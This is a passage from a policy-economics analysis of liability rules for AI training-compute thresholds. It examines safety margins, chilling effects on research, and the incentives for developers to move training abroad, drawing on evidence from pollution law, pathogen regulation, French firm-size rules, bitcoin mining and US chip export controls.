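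AI training would be harder to pass to a small firm than waste handling. A haulier with two trucks can carry dangerous chemicals, but a training run of 10^26 operations costs at least about $28 million in chip time at the prices used earlier. A company would more likely use a thinly funded subsidiary, which could transfer the model to its parent before any prosecution began. A legislature could prevent much of this by making the parent liable too, or by requiring anyone who trains near the threshold to hold insurance or post a bond.

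### Penalties and inspections

Studies of environmental enforcement take the liability rule as given and measure the effects of changes in penalties or inspections. In 2002, Sarah Stafford studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's sharp increase in civil penalties for hazardous-waste violations in the early 1990s. Violations fell afterwards, but by far less than the penalties had risen. If AI developers reacted similarly, raising a fine from $1 million to $10 million would deter less than hoped, though under Becker's formula neither fine would have much effect on a $2 billion training run.

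Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found a much stronger response to fines that regulators actually imposed. In their 2005 study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, one additional fine in a state reduced the state's violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Most mills already complied most of the time, so the absolute reduction was small. Most of the effect came from mills that had not been fined but had apparently concluded that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other non-monetary measures had no detectable effect. The Bank of Boston's penalty seems to have influenced other banks in the same way.

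Civil liability under the Clean Water Act is strict, so a mill that exceeds its limit owes a penalty whatever its managers knew. Criminal liability under the act requires at least negligence. The mills' response shows that companies will respond to civil fines that don't require proof of fault. It does not show that strict liability made them measure their pollution, because their permits already required them to regularly test their discharges and report the results. A compute law could likewise combine a separate duty to measure with a strict civil fine for any overrun.

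In 2008 Shimshack and Ward reported that fines also reduced pollution at mills that were already well within their limits. Discharges vary from day to day in ways managers don't fully control, so a mill keeps a safety margin and widens it when a fine seems more likely. This benefits the river, but an AI developer that reacted the same way would give up permitted compute and possibly useful research. A developer also has less need of a margin, because it can watch its total rise and stop the run, while a mill can't take back what it has discharged.

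The 2016 review by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues favoured inspections over punishment alone and found no clear effect from new laws by themselves. It did not compare laws by the mental state they required, but it gives legislators a reason to pay for inspections whether they choose strict liability or proof of knowledge.

### How far students and paper mills resemble AI developers

Students are a poor model of a company's board, which has months to decide and lawyers to consult. They may be a better model of an engineer deciding late at night whether to check a counter, but their attitudes to punishment may be unusual. McAdams cites an experiment by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety in which students were more averse to risk than prisoners. The students responded more than prisoners did to the severity of a punishment and less to its certainty. If the founders of AI start-ups enjoy risk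 more than the average student does, experiments on students will overstate how much large fines deter founders and understate how much audits do.

Much of the care in these experiments also came from concern for another person. Half the choices in Jena were careful even though the student had nothing to lose from an accident, and in Bonn people who cared more about others spent more on care when they owed nothing. An engineer who lets a run pass 10^26 operations harms nobody visible. Without a legal penalty, care about the exact total could therefore be much lower than 50 per cent, which would leave more room for a penalty to increase it.

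Like AI developers, the mills and waste companies had budgets, managers and shareholders, but there were hundreds or thousands of them. They did similar work under the same inspectors for years, so each could learn from what happened to the others. Only a handful of companies can afford to train at the threshold. The first fine might deter all of them, as fines deterred the paper mills, but until then they would have no example to learn from.

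## Whether research near a legal line is chilled

A developer with no example to learn from may decide to stay well below the threshold. Critics of AI bills say that fear of punishment would chill lawful research in this way. A compute threshold makes part of this effect measurable. For example, a developer that is allowed to use 10^26 operations but plans to use 0.74 × 10^26 has given up 26 per cent of what the law permits.

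### The size of the safety margin

Suppose a developer plans to use a fraction m of the threshold, and its forecast has a standard error of s. If errors are proportional to the plan and follow a normal distribution, the finished run will use m × (1 + sZ) of the threshold, where Z is a standard normal variable. The run goes over when

Z > (1/m − 1) / s.

Z exceeds 2.33 about once in a hundred times. To keep the chance of an accidental overrun at 1 per cent, the developer therefore has to plan for

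m = 1 / (1 + 2.33s).

The table compares this plan with one that would satisfy a recklessness rule. The second plan uses the 25 per cent break-even risk from the earlier example, so 0.67 replaces 2.33. The last column converts the 1 per cent margin into time, assuming that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, which was Epoch AI's central estimate for language models in 2024.

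| Standard error | Plan for a 1% chance of overrun | Plan for a 25% chance | Setback from the 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% of the threshold | 99% | 0.3 months |
| 5% | 90% | 97% | 1.3 months |
| 15% | 74% | 91% | 3.5 months |
| 30% | 59% | 83% | 6.1 months |

Under a knowledge rule the developer needs no margin before launch, because it can plan to use the whole threshold and stop when the counter reaches it. So the margin depends mostly on the mental-state rule. The licensing requirement has a separate and often larger effect. A developer that wants 2 × 10^26 operations and will not apply for a licence must give up half of them to comply with the requirement. With a 15 per cent error, strict liability makes it give up another 0.26 × 10^26.

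Few developers would need the larger margins if they could stop a run at any moment. With a counter accurate to 1 per cent, a laboratory could aim for 98 per cent of the threshold even if its original forecast was poor. But stopping early can leave the model worse, because engineers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) on a schedule that ends at a planned point.

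Measuring compute accurately does not resolve uncertainty about which compute the law includes. If generating synthetic data would add 25 per cent to the total and nobody knows whether it counts, a laboratory that wants to be safe either way must plan for 80 per cent of the threshold. A binding ruling would let it use the remaining 20 per cent without changing the mental-state rule.

A licence should also remove the need for a margin. The Center for AI Policy's draft allows up to 60 days for review, which is longer than the setback at a 5 per cent measurement error but shorter than the setback at 15 per cent. A laboratory would therefore do better to apply if it measures badly and to stay below the threshold if it measures well. This comparison leaves out fees and the risk of refusal, but it also ignores that a laboratory could prepare the run during the review. If the licence covered only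 a stated amount of compute, the laboratory would need a new margin below that amount.

### When uncertainty makes people less careful

A 1 per cent risk is a cautious executive's target. A developer that cares only about average profit might choose a much higher one, or ignore the threshold altogether. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, help to explain why. They found that a profit-maximising firm that does not know exactly where a court will draw the line may do either too much or too little of the regulated activity.

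In their model, x is the amount of the activity, L(x) is the harm it does to others and F(x) is the chance that a court will hold the firm liable. A liable firm pays for all the harm. At the level that is best for society, x*, the firm's gain from doing slightly more is

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*).

The first term is the additional harm the firm expects not to pay for. The second is the cost of becoming slightly more likely to pay full damages. If the first is larger, the firm does too much, and if the second is larger, it does too little. Becker's analysis contains only the first effect, because he was mostly concerned with people who either commit a crime or don't.

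The same two effects appear with a fixed fine for crossing a compute threshold. Suppose each extra percentage point of the threshold that a laboratory uses is worth $5 million to it, up to 120 per cent, and that under strict liability it has a 50 per cent chance of a $500 million fine if it exceeds the threshold. The middle column of the next table shows the most profitable plan.

| Standard error | Fixed fine of $500 million | Fine of $20 million per percentage point over |
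|---|---|---|
| None | 100% of the threshold | 100% |
| 5% | 92% | 100% |
| 15% | 86% | 98% |
| 30% | 120% | 92% |

At first, more uncertainty makes the laboratory more cautious. When uncertainty reaches 30 per cent, the caution disappears, because each extra point of compute raises the chance of an overrun by at most about 1.5 percentage points. That adds less than $4 million to the expected fine, while the laboratory gains $5 million, so it keeps adding compute.

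Calfee and Craswell trace excessive caution to the penalty for a slight violation. If the fine starts at zero and rises with the excess, a firm gains almost nothing by avoiding a small overrun. The last column applies this idea with a fine of $20 million for each point over the threshold. Their formula gives that figure by dividing the harm per point, $5 million, by the 25 per cent chance that a run planned for exactly 100 per cent will go over and lead to conviction. The margins nearly vanish for the smaller errors, although liability is still strict. A company that deliberately trained at ten times the threshold would owe $18 billion, far more than its $2 billion gain.

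So a legislature can reduce the chill on research by scaling fines to the size of the overrun, as well as through the mental-state requirement. Prison penalties are harder to scale this way, because a conviction for a 1 per cent overrun could end an executive's career even if the sentence were a week. The argument for requiring some awareness is therefore stronger for prison than for fines.

Legal uncertainty may cost firms money even when it does not change their plans. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarises a model in which greater uncertainty harms risk-neutral firms if the authorities are more likely to pursue larger violations. An AI agency would probably do the same, since large secret training runs are easier to find than small overruns.

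### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

American biologists faced a similar situation after the anthrax letters of 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 created new crimes and required laboratories to register before working with listed "select agents", such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. *Pathogen Security*, a later review, cites a warning by Casadevall and Relman that such rules might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

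In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues compared publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, using research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the controls, as a baseline. They had expected the laws to harm research, but it mostly grew. After 2002 there were more papers, authors and newcomers, and more organisations worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few institutions.

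The cost of each paper, however, rose roughly two- to fivefold. Casman told *The Scientist* ("Biosecurity laws hobble research") that an average of 17 anthrax papers appeared per $1 million of funding before 2002, and only three afterwards. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

It is hard to say how much of the extra cost came from the laws. As Graber points out in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, the Bush administration increased funding at the same time as the laws added procedural steps and restricted who could do the work. If funding rises tenfold and output only doubles, papers per dollar fall by 80 per cent even if the laws have no effect. New money may also have gone into secure buildings and drug development, which produce few papers at first. The growth figures, by contrast, could hide harm from the laws, since the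 field might have grown even faster without them.

One result does look like a chill in the strict sense. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists shrank in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, which is the most obvious reason to need a licence. But such collaboration grew in Ebola research, so a general fear of prosecution cannot be the whole explanation.

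These figures also provide no evidence about strict liability, because the main possession offences applied to people who possessed the material knowingly. Biologists usually know what is in their freezers, but it was less clear whether they possessed it lawfully. According to NIH's *USA Patriot Act*, a summary for researchers, the law punishes possession of an agent in a type or quantity not "reasonably justified" by a peaceful purpose such as genuine research. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. The article describes fear among prominent scientists after the first prosecutions, which a requirement to prove that Foral knew he had anthrax would not have eased.

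### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

The best-known of those prosecutions began in January 2003, when Thomas Butler, chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech's health sciences centre, reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing. The FBI arrived within hours. He eventually said he had destroyed them by accident. Prosecutors brought 15 charges in April and added 54 in August, many of them about his contracts with drug companies.

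The jury convicted Butler on 47 of the 69 counts, but only three concerned plague, according to the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Butler* (2005). Those three were for sending samples to Tanzania without an export licence, breaking the rules on hazardous materials and describing the contents on the waybill as "laboratory materials". The other 44 convictions were for fraud, theft and similar crimes involving the contracts. The jury acquitted him of nine other charges of illegally transporting plague and of lying to the FBI. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

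Butler argued on appeal that he had not broken the export and hazardous-materials rules willfully. The appeals court disagreed, citing evidence that he had properly shipped dangerous goods more than 30 times and kept a document in his office saying that exporting plague required a permit. At sentencing, he had told the district court that the bacteria belonged to the Tanzanian government, that he was returning them for humanitarian reasons and that no one was harmed.

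Colleagues saw Thomas Butler as a scientist in trouble over his research. Miller reported in *Thomas Butler loses appeal* that a National Academy of Sciences committee met on the day he lost his appeal to discuss how to help him find work. Scientists who heard only that a plague researcher had gone to prison may have overestimated their own risk, since most had no secret contracts with drug companies. If scientists' fear depends on headlines, a willfulness requirement offers limited protection against a chilling effect on research, even when courts apply it carefully.

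The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export agency, also brought a civil case over the same shipment, accusing Butler of four regulatory violations, including the unlicensed export. Like chip exporters, researchers already faced both strict civil liability and criminal liability that required willfulness, much as they would under most of the AI bills. The Butler case therefore cannot show how much of their response was to each kind of liability.

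### French firms with 49 employees

French companies also worry about a legal line, but unlike the biologists, they can measure almost exactly how close they are to it. A firm with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report its labour contracts monthly, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007, covering about 200,000 manufacturing firms, to study how companies respond.

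Many French firms stop growing at 49 workers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France has a bulge just below 50 workers and a shortage just above, up to about 59. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 workers had the same number a year later, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47 and 2 per cent of firms with 52. Firms in the bulge were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some of the better ones may have chosen not to grow.

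Garicano and colleagues worked backwards from the distribution to the cost of the rules. They estimate that the duties act like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, partly offset by a fixed saving worth 94 per cent of one worker's wage. (They suggest that collecting the required information may help firms to run themselves better.) At the fiftieth worker the net cost is

50 × 0.023 − 0.94 = 0.21

of a worker's annual wage. That modest step is enough to hold firms back, and for larger firms the cost keeps rising.

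The bulge mostly reflects firms avoiding regulatory burdens, and hardly any fear of crossing the line by accident. A manager who wants to stay under 50 employees can employ 49 and does not need to stop at 45 to be safe. Developers who can measure their compute accurately might similarly bunch at 98 or 99 per cent of a compute threshold to avoid applying for a licence, whether the law imposes strict liability or requires proof of knowledge.

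This suggests that a legislature could tell the two effects apart by changing one rule and keeping the other. A heavier licensing burden should put more developers in the bulge. A stricter mental-state rule should move the bulge further below the threshold, to 90 per cent of it if the typical error is 5 per cent and to 74 per cent if the error is 15 per cent.

### Looking for clusters and withheld models

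The test would be hard to run on public data about AI models. Garicano and colleagues show that random error can hide a real bulge. They estimated the error in French firm sizes at about 12 per cent, and at 50 per cent the effect of the law would be almost impossible to see. Outsiders' two methods of estimating training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and there are only dozens of large models, compared with 200,000 French firms. A smooth distribution around 10^25 or 10^26 operations would therefore be weak evidence that nobody was avoiding the line. A regulator with the developers' own totals could learn much more.

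Even a clear cluster of AI models just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute would not show that strict criminal liability chills research, because the Act enforces its duties with administrative fines that require fault. The cluster would be more like the bulge of French firms just below 50 employees, the size at which additional regulations begin to apply.

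Withheld releases are easier to see than abandoned plans. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model, which handles images and text, in the European Union, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main concern was data protection law. Meta still planned to offer the largest text-only Llama 3 model there, although training that model had taken almost four times the AI Act's compute threshold. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled seven months earlier that data protection fines require an intentional or negligent breach, so a fault requirement was not enough to reassure Meta. Companies lobbying against a law have reasons to exaggerate how much it discourages them, but Meta did at least give up some European users.

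### What critics of the AI bills fear

Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill worry mainly about how much it forbids. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would make AI already in use illegal. Besides superintelligence, the bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six characteristics it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, and hacking is also on the list.

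Reason also reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, which the sponsors' summary left open. A recklessness rule protects a laboratory that forecasts its compute honestly, but it gives much less protection here. Any leading laboratory knows that its models help with AI research, so it could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk that a court would find the trait. A knowledge rule might not help much either if the laboratory's own tests had found the trait.

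Developers also have no obvious safety margin to keep. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Reason accepts that people could debate whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating. A developer can train with 10 per cent less compute, but it does not know how to make a model 10 per cent less likely to meet that description. The definition of superintelligence, as Sanders and Casar summarise it, includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so whether a model meets it could depend on a technique that somebody else discovers later.

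Calfee and Craswell's analysis suggests that such vagueness could lead to too much caution or too little, depending on the penalty and the chance of conviction. With 20 years in prison at stake, too much caution seems more likely. A legislature could reduce the vagueness by naming the tests a model must fail before the ban applies. Casar has since called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, an important priority. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A narrower bill would therefore need a definition that developers could apply.

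The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to what the bill would deliberately stop, rather than to a chilling effect. He advocates regulation, wants an AI agency, and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country. Neither a different mental-state requirement nor a perfect compute counter would resolve that objection.

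A 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047 suggests that requiring proof of knowledge may not end the argument over chilled research. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Opponents warned founders that they could go to prison over safety statements made under penalty of perjury. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that perjury requires a knowing lie and that honest mistakes would not count. The warnings continued, and legislators replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one before the governor vetoed the bill.

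Supporters of thresholds can reply that few developers work close enough to them to need a margin. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If 100 planned models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, about two would fall between the safe plan and the 10^26 threshold with a 5 per cent error, and about 11 with a 30 per cent error. It would be clear whether the rest needed a licence.

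That is a good answer to the claim that strict liability at 10^26 operations would deter AI research in general, at least among researchers who understand the rule. It is less informative about the value of the work in the gap, and the French firms that held back were among the more productive ones. The answer is also weaker at lower thresholds. At 10^25 operations, a run could cost as little as $2.8 million in chip time, which a well-funded university group might afford. In the earlier comparison of three developers, strict liability discouraged the university most.

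## Whether firms would move training abroad

A developer that finds the law at home too risky can abandon the training run or train the same model in another country. A regulator would usually prefer that the developer abandon the run, because a model trained abroad may be just as dangerous and is harder to inspect.

### The condition for moving

Let L be the cost of licensing at home, including delay and the risk of refusal, and P the expected penalty there. M is the cost of moving, and P* is the expected penalty in the other country. The developer moves when

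L + P > M + P*.

A laboratory that plans to stay below the threshold needs no licence, so L is zero. If it has a 1 per cent chance of crossing by accident, a 50 per cent chance of detection after that, and a fine of $500 million, strict liability gives it an expected penalty of

0.01 × 0.5 × $500 million = $2.5 million.

Under a knowledge rule P would be close to zero, so $2.5 million is roughly what strict liability adds to the case for leaving.

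The $2.5 million saving is small in this business. The laboratory with 100,000 chips would pay about $125 million to use them for 26 days, so the saving is 2 per cent of its bill. It would disappear if chips abroad cost four cents more an hour, and rental prices move by more than this in a month. The price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). A change of that size in the laboratory's bill would come to almost $9 million.

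Moving a training run abroad can be cheap for a developer that rents its chips. Thirty trillion tokens of text fit on about half a dozen large hard drives, and the engineers can work from where they are. But the developer has to find 100,000 available chips elsewhere, and it may have to break a lease at home. A 10 per cent cancellation charge would be $12.5 million, five times the expected fine.

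For a company that builds its own data centre, the cost of strict liability is best compared with the cost of opening late. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre and finds that opening an American one three months late would cost about $178 million, or roughly $2 million a day. Strict liability would therefore cost the careful laboratory about as much as one day's delay. The model rests on public data and many contestable assumptions, but its estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 or more to materially change the comparison.

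### Prison, repeated runs and refused licences

The $2.5 million cost of strict liability does not include the risk of prison. The laboratory's chance of conviction is 0.5 per cent, and an executive with $10 million to lose would pay about $115,000 or $430,000 to remove that risk, depending on which of the two types described earlier they are. If the company had to compensate ten managers at the higher rate, the total cost would rise to $6.8 million. Some executives might refuse the risk at any price, but they could insist on a larger safety margin as easily as on a foreign data centre. Moving training abroad would not protect them if the home country's law applied to its citizens everywhere.

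Fifty such runs would matter more, with an expected cost of $125 million and a 22 per cent chance of at least one conviction, and might influence where a company builds. But a company that expected to train fifty models just under the threshold would probably apply for a licence instead.

| What the developer faces at home | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| One run with a 1% chance of crossing | $2.5 million |
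| The same, with compensation for ten cautious managers | $6.8 million |
| One run with a 23% chance of crossing | $57 million |
| Fifty runs, each with a 1% chance of crossing | $125 million |
| A 10% chance that the agency refuses a $2 billion run | $200 million |
| A 60-day licence review with 100,000 chips idle | $288 million |
| Certain refusal of a $2 billion run | $2 billion |

The figure is much larger for a laboratory that measures poorly. The laboratory with a 23 per cent chance of crossing the threshold would pay up to $50 million, the value of the run it had to cancel, to train somewhere with a knowledge rule. But it could remove most of its forecasting error for about $1 million, so it would leave only if it were both careless and unusually mobile.

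Licensing itself can cost far more than strict liability. Few laboratories would leave 100,000 chips idle for 60 days during a review, but even a tenth of the resulting loss would be more than ten times the $2.5 million cost of strict liability. For a developer whose application the agency has refused, the loss is the full $2 billion, and the mental-state requirement makes no difference, because the developer would be convicted under any of the four rules if it trained anyway.

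### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

In 2021 China drove out Bitcoin mining, an industry that, like AI training, depends mainly on chips and electricity. Miners compete for new coins by using specialised machines to guess the answers to numerical puzzles. Earlier figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, put China's share of the world's mining power at about 44 per cent in May 2021. The authorities then began closing mines, and the recorded share was zero in July and August.

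The United States gained most, with its share of Bitcoin mining rising from about 17 per cent in April 2021 to 37.84 per cent in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Kazakhstan had about 13 per cent. These are shares of a changing total, so they do not show where individual machines went, and part of the American rise came from new equipment.

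Many miners stayed in China despite the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that by January 2022 China was back in second place, with a 21.11 per cent share. Forkast reported that the country's recorded mining power jumped from zero to 30.47 exahashes (30.47 billion billion guesses) a second in September 2021, the month the government completed its ban. Nobody could have installed that many machines in a few weeks. More likely, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, miners had hidden behind overseas internet addresses until they thought it was safe. Measured by share, about half of China's mining went underground and the rest moved abroad or closed.

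AI developers would find it harder to hide than cryptocurrency miners did. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can scatter them among warehouses, which is impractical for the chips in a training run. Moving abroad might be almost as easy for developers as it was for miners, at least for those who rent their computing power. But China banned mining altogether, which put miners in the position of a developer that has been refused a licence. Their departure shows how an industry responds to losing its whole business, and is little evidence of how one would respond to a 2 per cent increase in costs.

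### Factories and pollution rules

Research on pollution rules is a better guide to how firms respond to ordinary compliance costs. Economists have looked for decades for "pollution havens", countries that attract dirty industries with lax rules, and most have found modest effects. In 2008 Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. They estimated that, for the average industry, the cost of controlling pollution raised net imports by an amount equal to 10 per cent of the total growth in trade.

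Rema Hanna looked at companies instead of trade, and estimated in 2010 that the Clean Air Act led the American multinationals it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. These companies did not favour developing countries, where environmental rules are usually weaker.

Firms seem to move more readily over short distances. Michael Greenstone found in 2002 that American counties under stricter Clean Air Act rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years, compared with counties under looser rules. Some of those jobs probably went to the counties with looser rules, so the figure overstates the national loss. By the same logic, a compute law in one American state would push more training runs into neighbouring states than a federal law would push into other countries.

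Averages also understate the effect on industries that move easily. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier showed in 2005 that pollution costs affect imports more in these "footloose" industries, and that many of the heaviest polluters are not footloose. One industry that does move easily is car battery recycling. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that it shifted to Mexico after the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, and that more babies near the Mexican plants were then born underweight.

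AI training resembles both industries that are hard to move and those that move easily. A data centre is as hard to move as a steelworks, but a training run on rented computers is easier to move abroad than a lorry-load of old batteries, as long as somebody there has the chips.

### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

AI developers have already moved training across borders on a large scale because of a shortage of chips at home. In November 2025, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. Offshore training had grown steadily since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

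The companies leased machines from non-Chinese owners, which American law allowed. DeepSeek, which had bought many Nvidia chips before the bans, trained in China. Companies also may not send private data out of China, so a developer that customises a model on a local client's records has to do that work there.

By 2026 this was a large part of Chinese computing. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad. About two-thirds of that rental demand goes to South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the national total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the two estimates are compatible, the overseas part is about 640,000 H100s, enough for some 22 runs of 10^26 operations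 at the same time, each lasting 100 days. (Many of those chips serve customers instead of training models.)

American officials had long known about the practice. In August 2026, the Commerce Department's enforcement staff were listing the countries where it happened, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May 2026 that Washington might have deliberately left the gap open to monitor Chinese companies, preserve business for American suppliers and keep an option in reserve.

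The gap narrowed abruptly in November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Chinese developers hurried to reserve overseas chips before the government acted (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). A new rule took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip controls.

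Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers many data centres that are too small for a training run near the usual threshold.

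The rule requires a licence only if the supplier knows its chips will serve Chinese companies. Export regulations, like the Model Penal Code, count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but suppliers could still gain from staying unsure who owns their customers, as Hamdani's argument implies.

Chinese developers felt the effects within days. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing sources, that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI might have to postpone its next flagship model into 2027, although obstacles to copying American models' answers had already delayed it. *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware) describes one attempt to find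 computing in another region, mostly for serving models, though Moonshot also asked about training. Because the rule applies worldwide, such a search is much less likely to succeed.

### What decides where data centres go

The Chinese companies went where they could get chips, but companies that can buy chips anywhere look first for electricity. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre, worth roughly $10 billion in total, about $550 million over its life. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing the usual state tax incentives would cost $338 million.

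Speed therefore matters most in their ranking of ten countries. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These figures do not account for the war in Iran, which could push the Emirates from first place to sixth if it dragged on. Servers are by far the largest expense and their price is similar everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

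*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) lists land, electricity and a growing market as South-East Asia's attractions for both American and Chinese companies. Malaysia drew 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026).

Investment can leave a country faster than data centres can. Bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled before the American rule came out. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told local partners by 1 December that it was temporarily suspending shipments. Law can clearly determine where training happens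 when it controls access to chips. None of these accounts mentions criminal liability for miscounting operations, which is unsurprising at $2.5 million a run.

### What holds developers in place

A country can apply its criminal law to its own citizens and companies abroad. The United States has done so since 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids Americans to bribe foreign officials. An AI law would have to state this clearly, because American courts presume that a statute applies only at home unless Congress indicates otherwise. It would also have to cover foreign subsidiaries. The November rule goes by where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a training law could do the same. A company could then escape the law only by moving its headquarters, which is much harder than renting chips in Johor.

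Current chip controls would do little to stop American developers from moving training abroad, although they are powerful against Chinese developers. The November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters that file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American laboratory without a training licence could therefore equip a Malaysian data centre with Nvidia chips.

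Congress could close this route by making the exemption depend on having a training licence. The government has already written chip export rules that control what happens after the export. According to Mondaq, a January 2025 rule would have required companies with a worldwide authorisation to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in approved countries. The government never enforced that rule and has now rescinded it. The conditions for selling certain chips to China require buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

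Restricting market access works whatever chips a developer uses. The 2024 Senate bill covered any model that people in the United States could use, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. If a developer expects 40 per cent of a model's $2 billion value to come from customers at home, a ban on selling it there would cost the developer $800 million. The threat of a ban would not deter a company that keeps its model for internal use, or one that publishes the weights and doesn't need to sell anything.

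Host countries may also cooperate. Malaysia said in November that it was working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling. It had good reason to, since countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and new licence requirements under the American rule. A small country whose data centres depend on American chips can't easily shelter firms from American law.

### Countries with different mental-state rules

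If one country adopted strict liability and another required proof of knowledge, a few developers might choose the second for that reason. Most would be the ones that measure badly. If moving costs $10 million, leaving pays when

(chance of crossing) × 0.5 × $500 million > $10 million,

which is true only when the chance of crossing is above 4 per cent. The laboratory with a 1 per cent risk stays, and the one with a 23 per cent risk goes. The country with the laxer rule would collect the careless developers, and its regulators would have the hardest cases to supervise.

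The rule could also determine which site a firm chooses when the sites are otherwise equal. A customer of a large cloud company may be able to choose a data centre in another country at almost no extra cost, in which case even a $2.5 million gain would justify moving. A legislature could prevent this by applying its law based on where the developer has its headquarters.

Governments might compete to attract such runs. Hosting one could bring a small country $5 million in wages and taxes. With a 4 per cent chance of crossing the threshold and a $300 million loss if that happens, the expected harm is $12 million. A host that bears 1 per cent of that harm has an expected loss of only $120,000, and other countries bear the rest. Evidence from other industries suggests that lax rules alone do little to attract firms, since the multinationals Hanna studied did not favour poorer countries and the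 largest recorded gain in bitcoin mining was in the United States. However, neither industry could choose freely among host countries.

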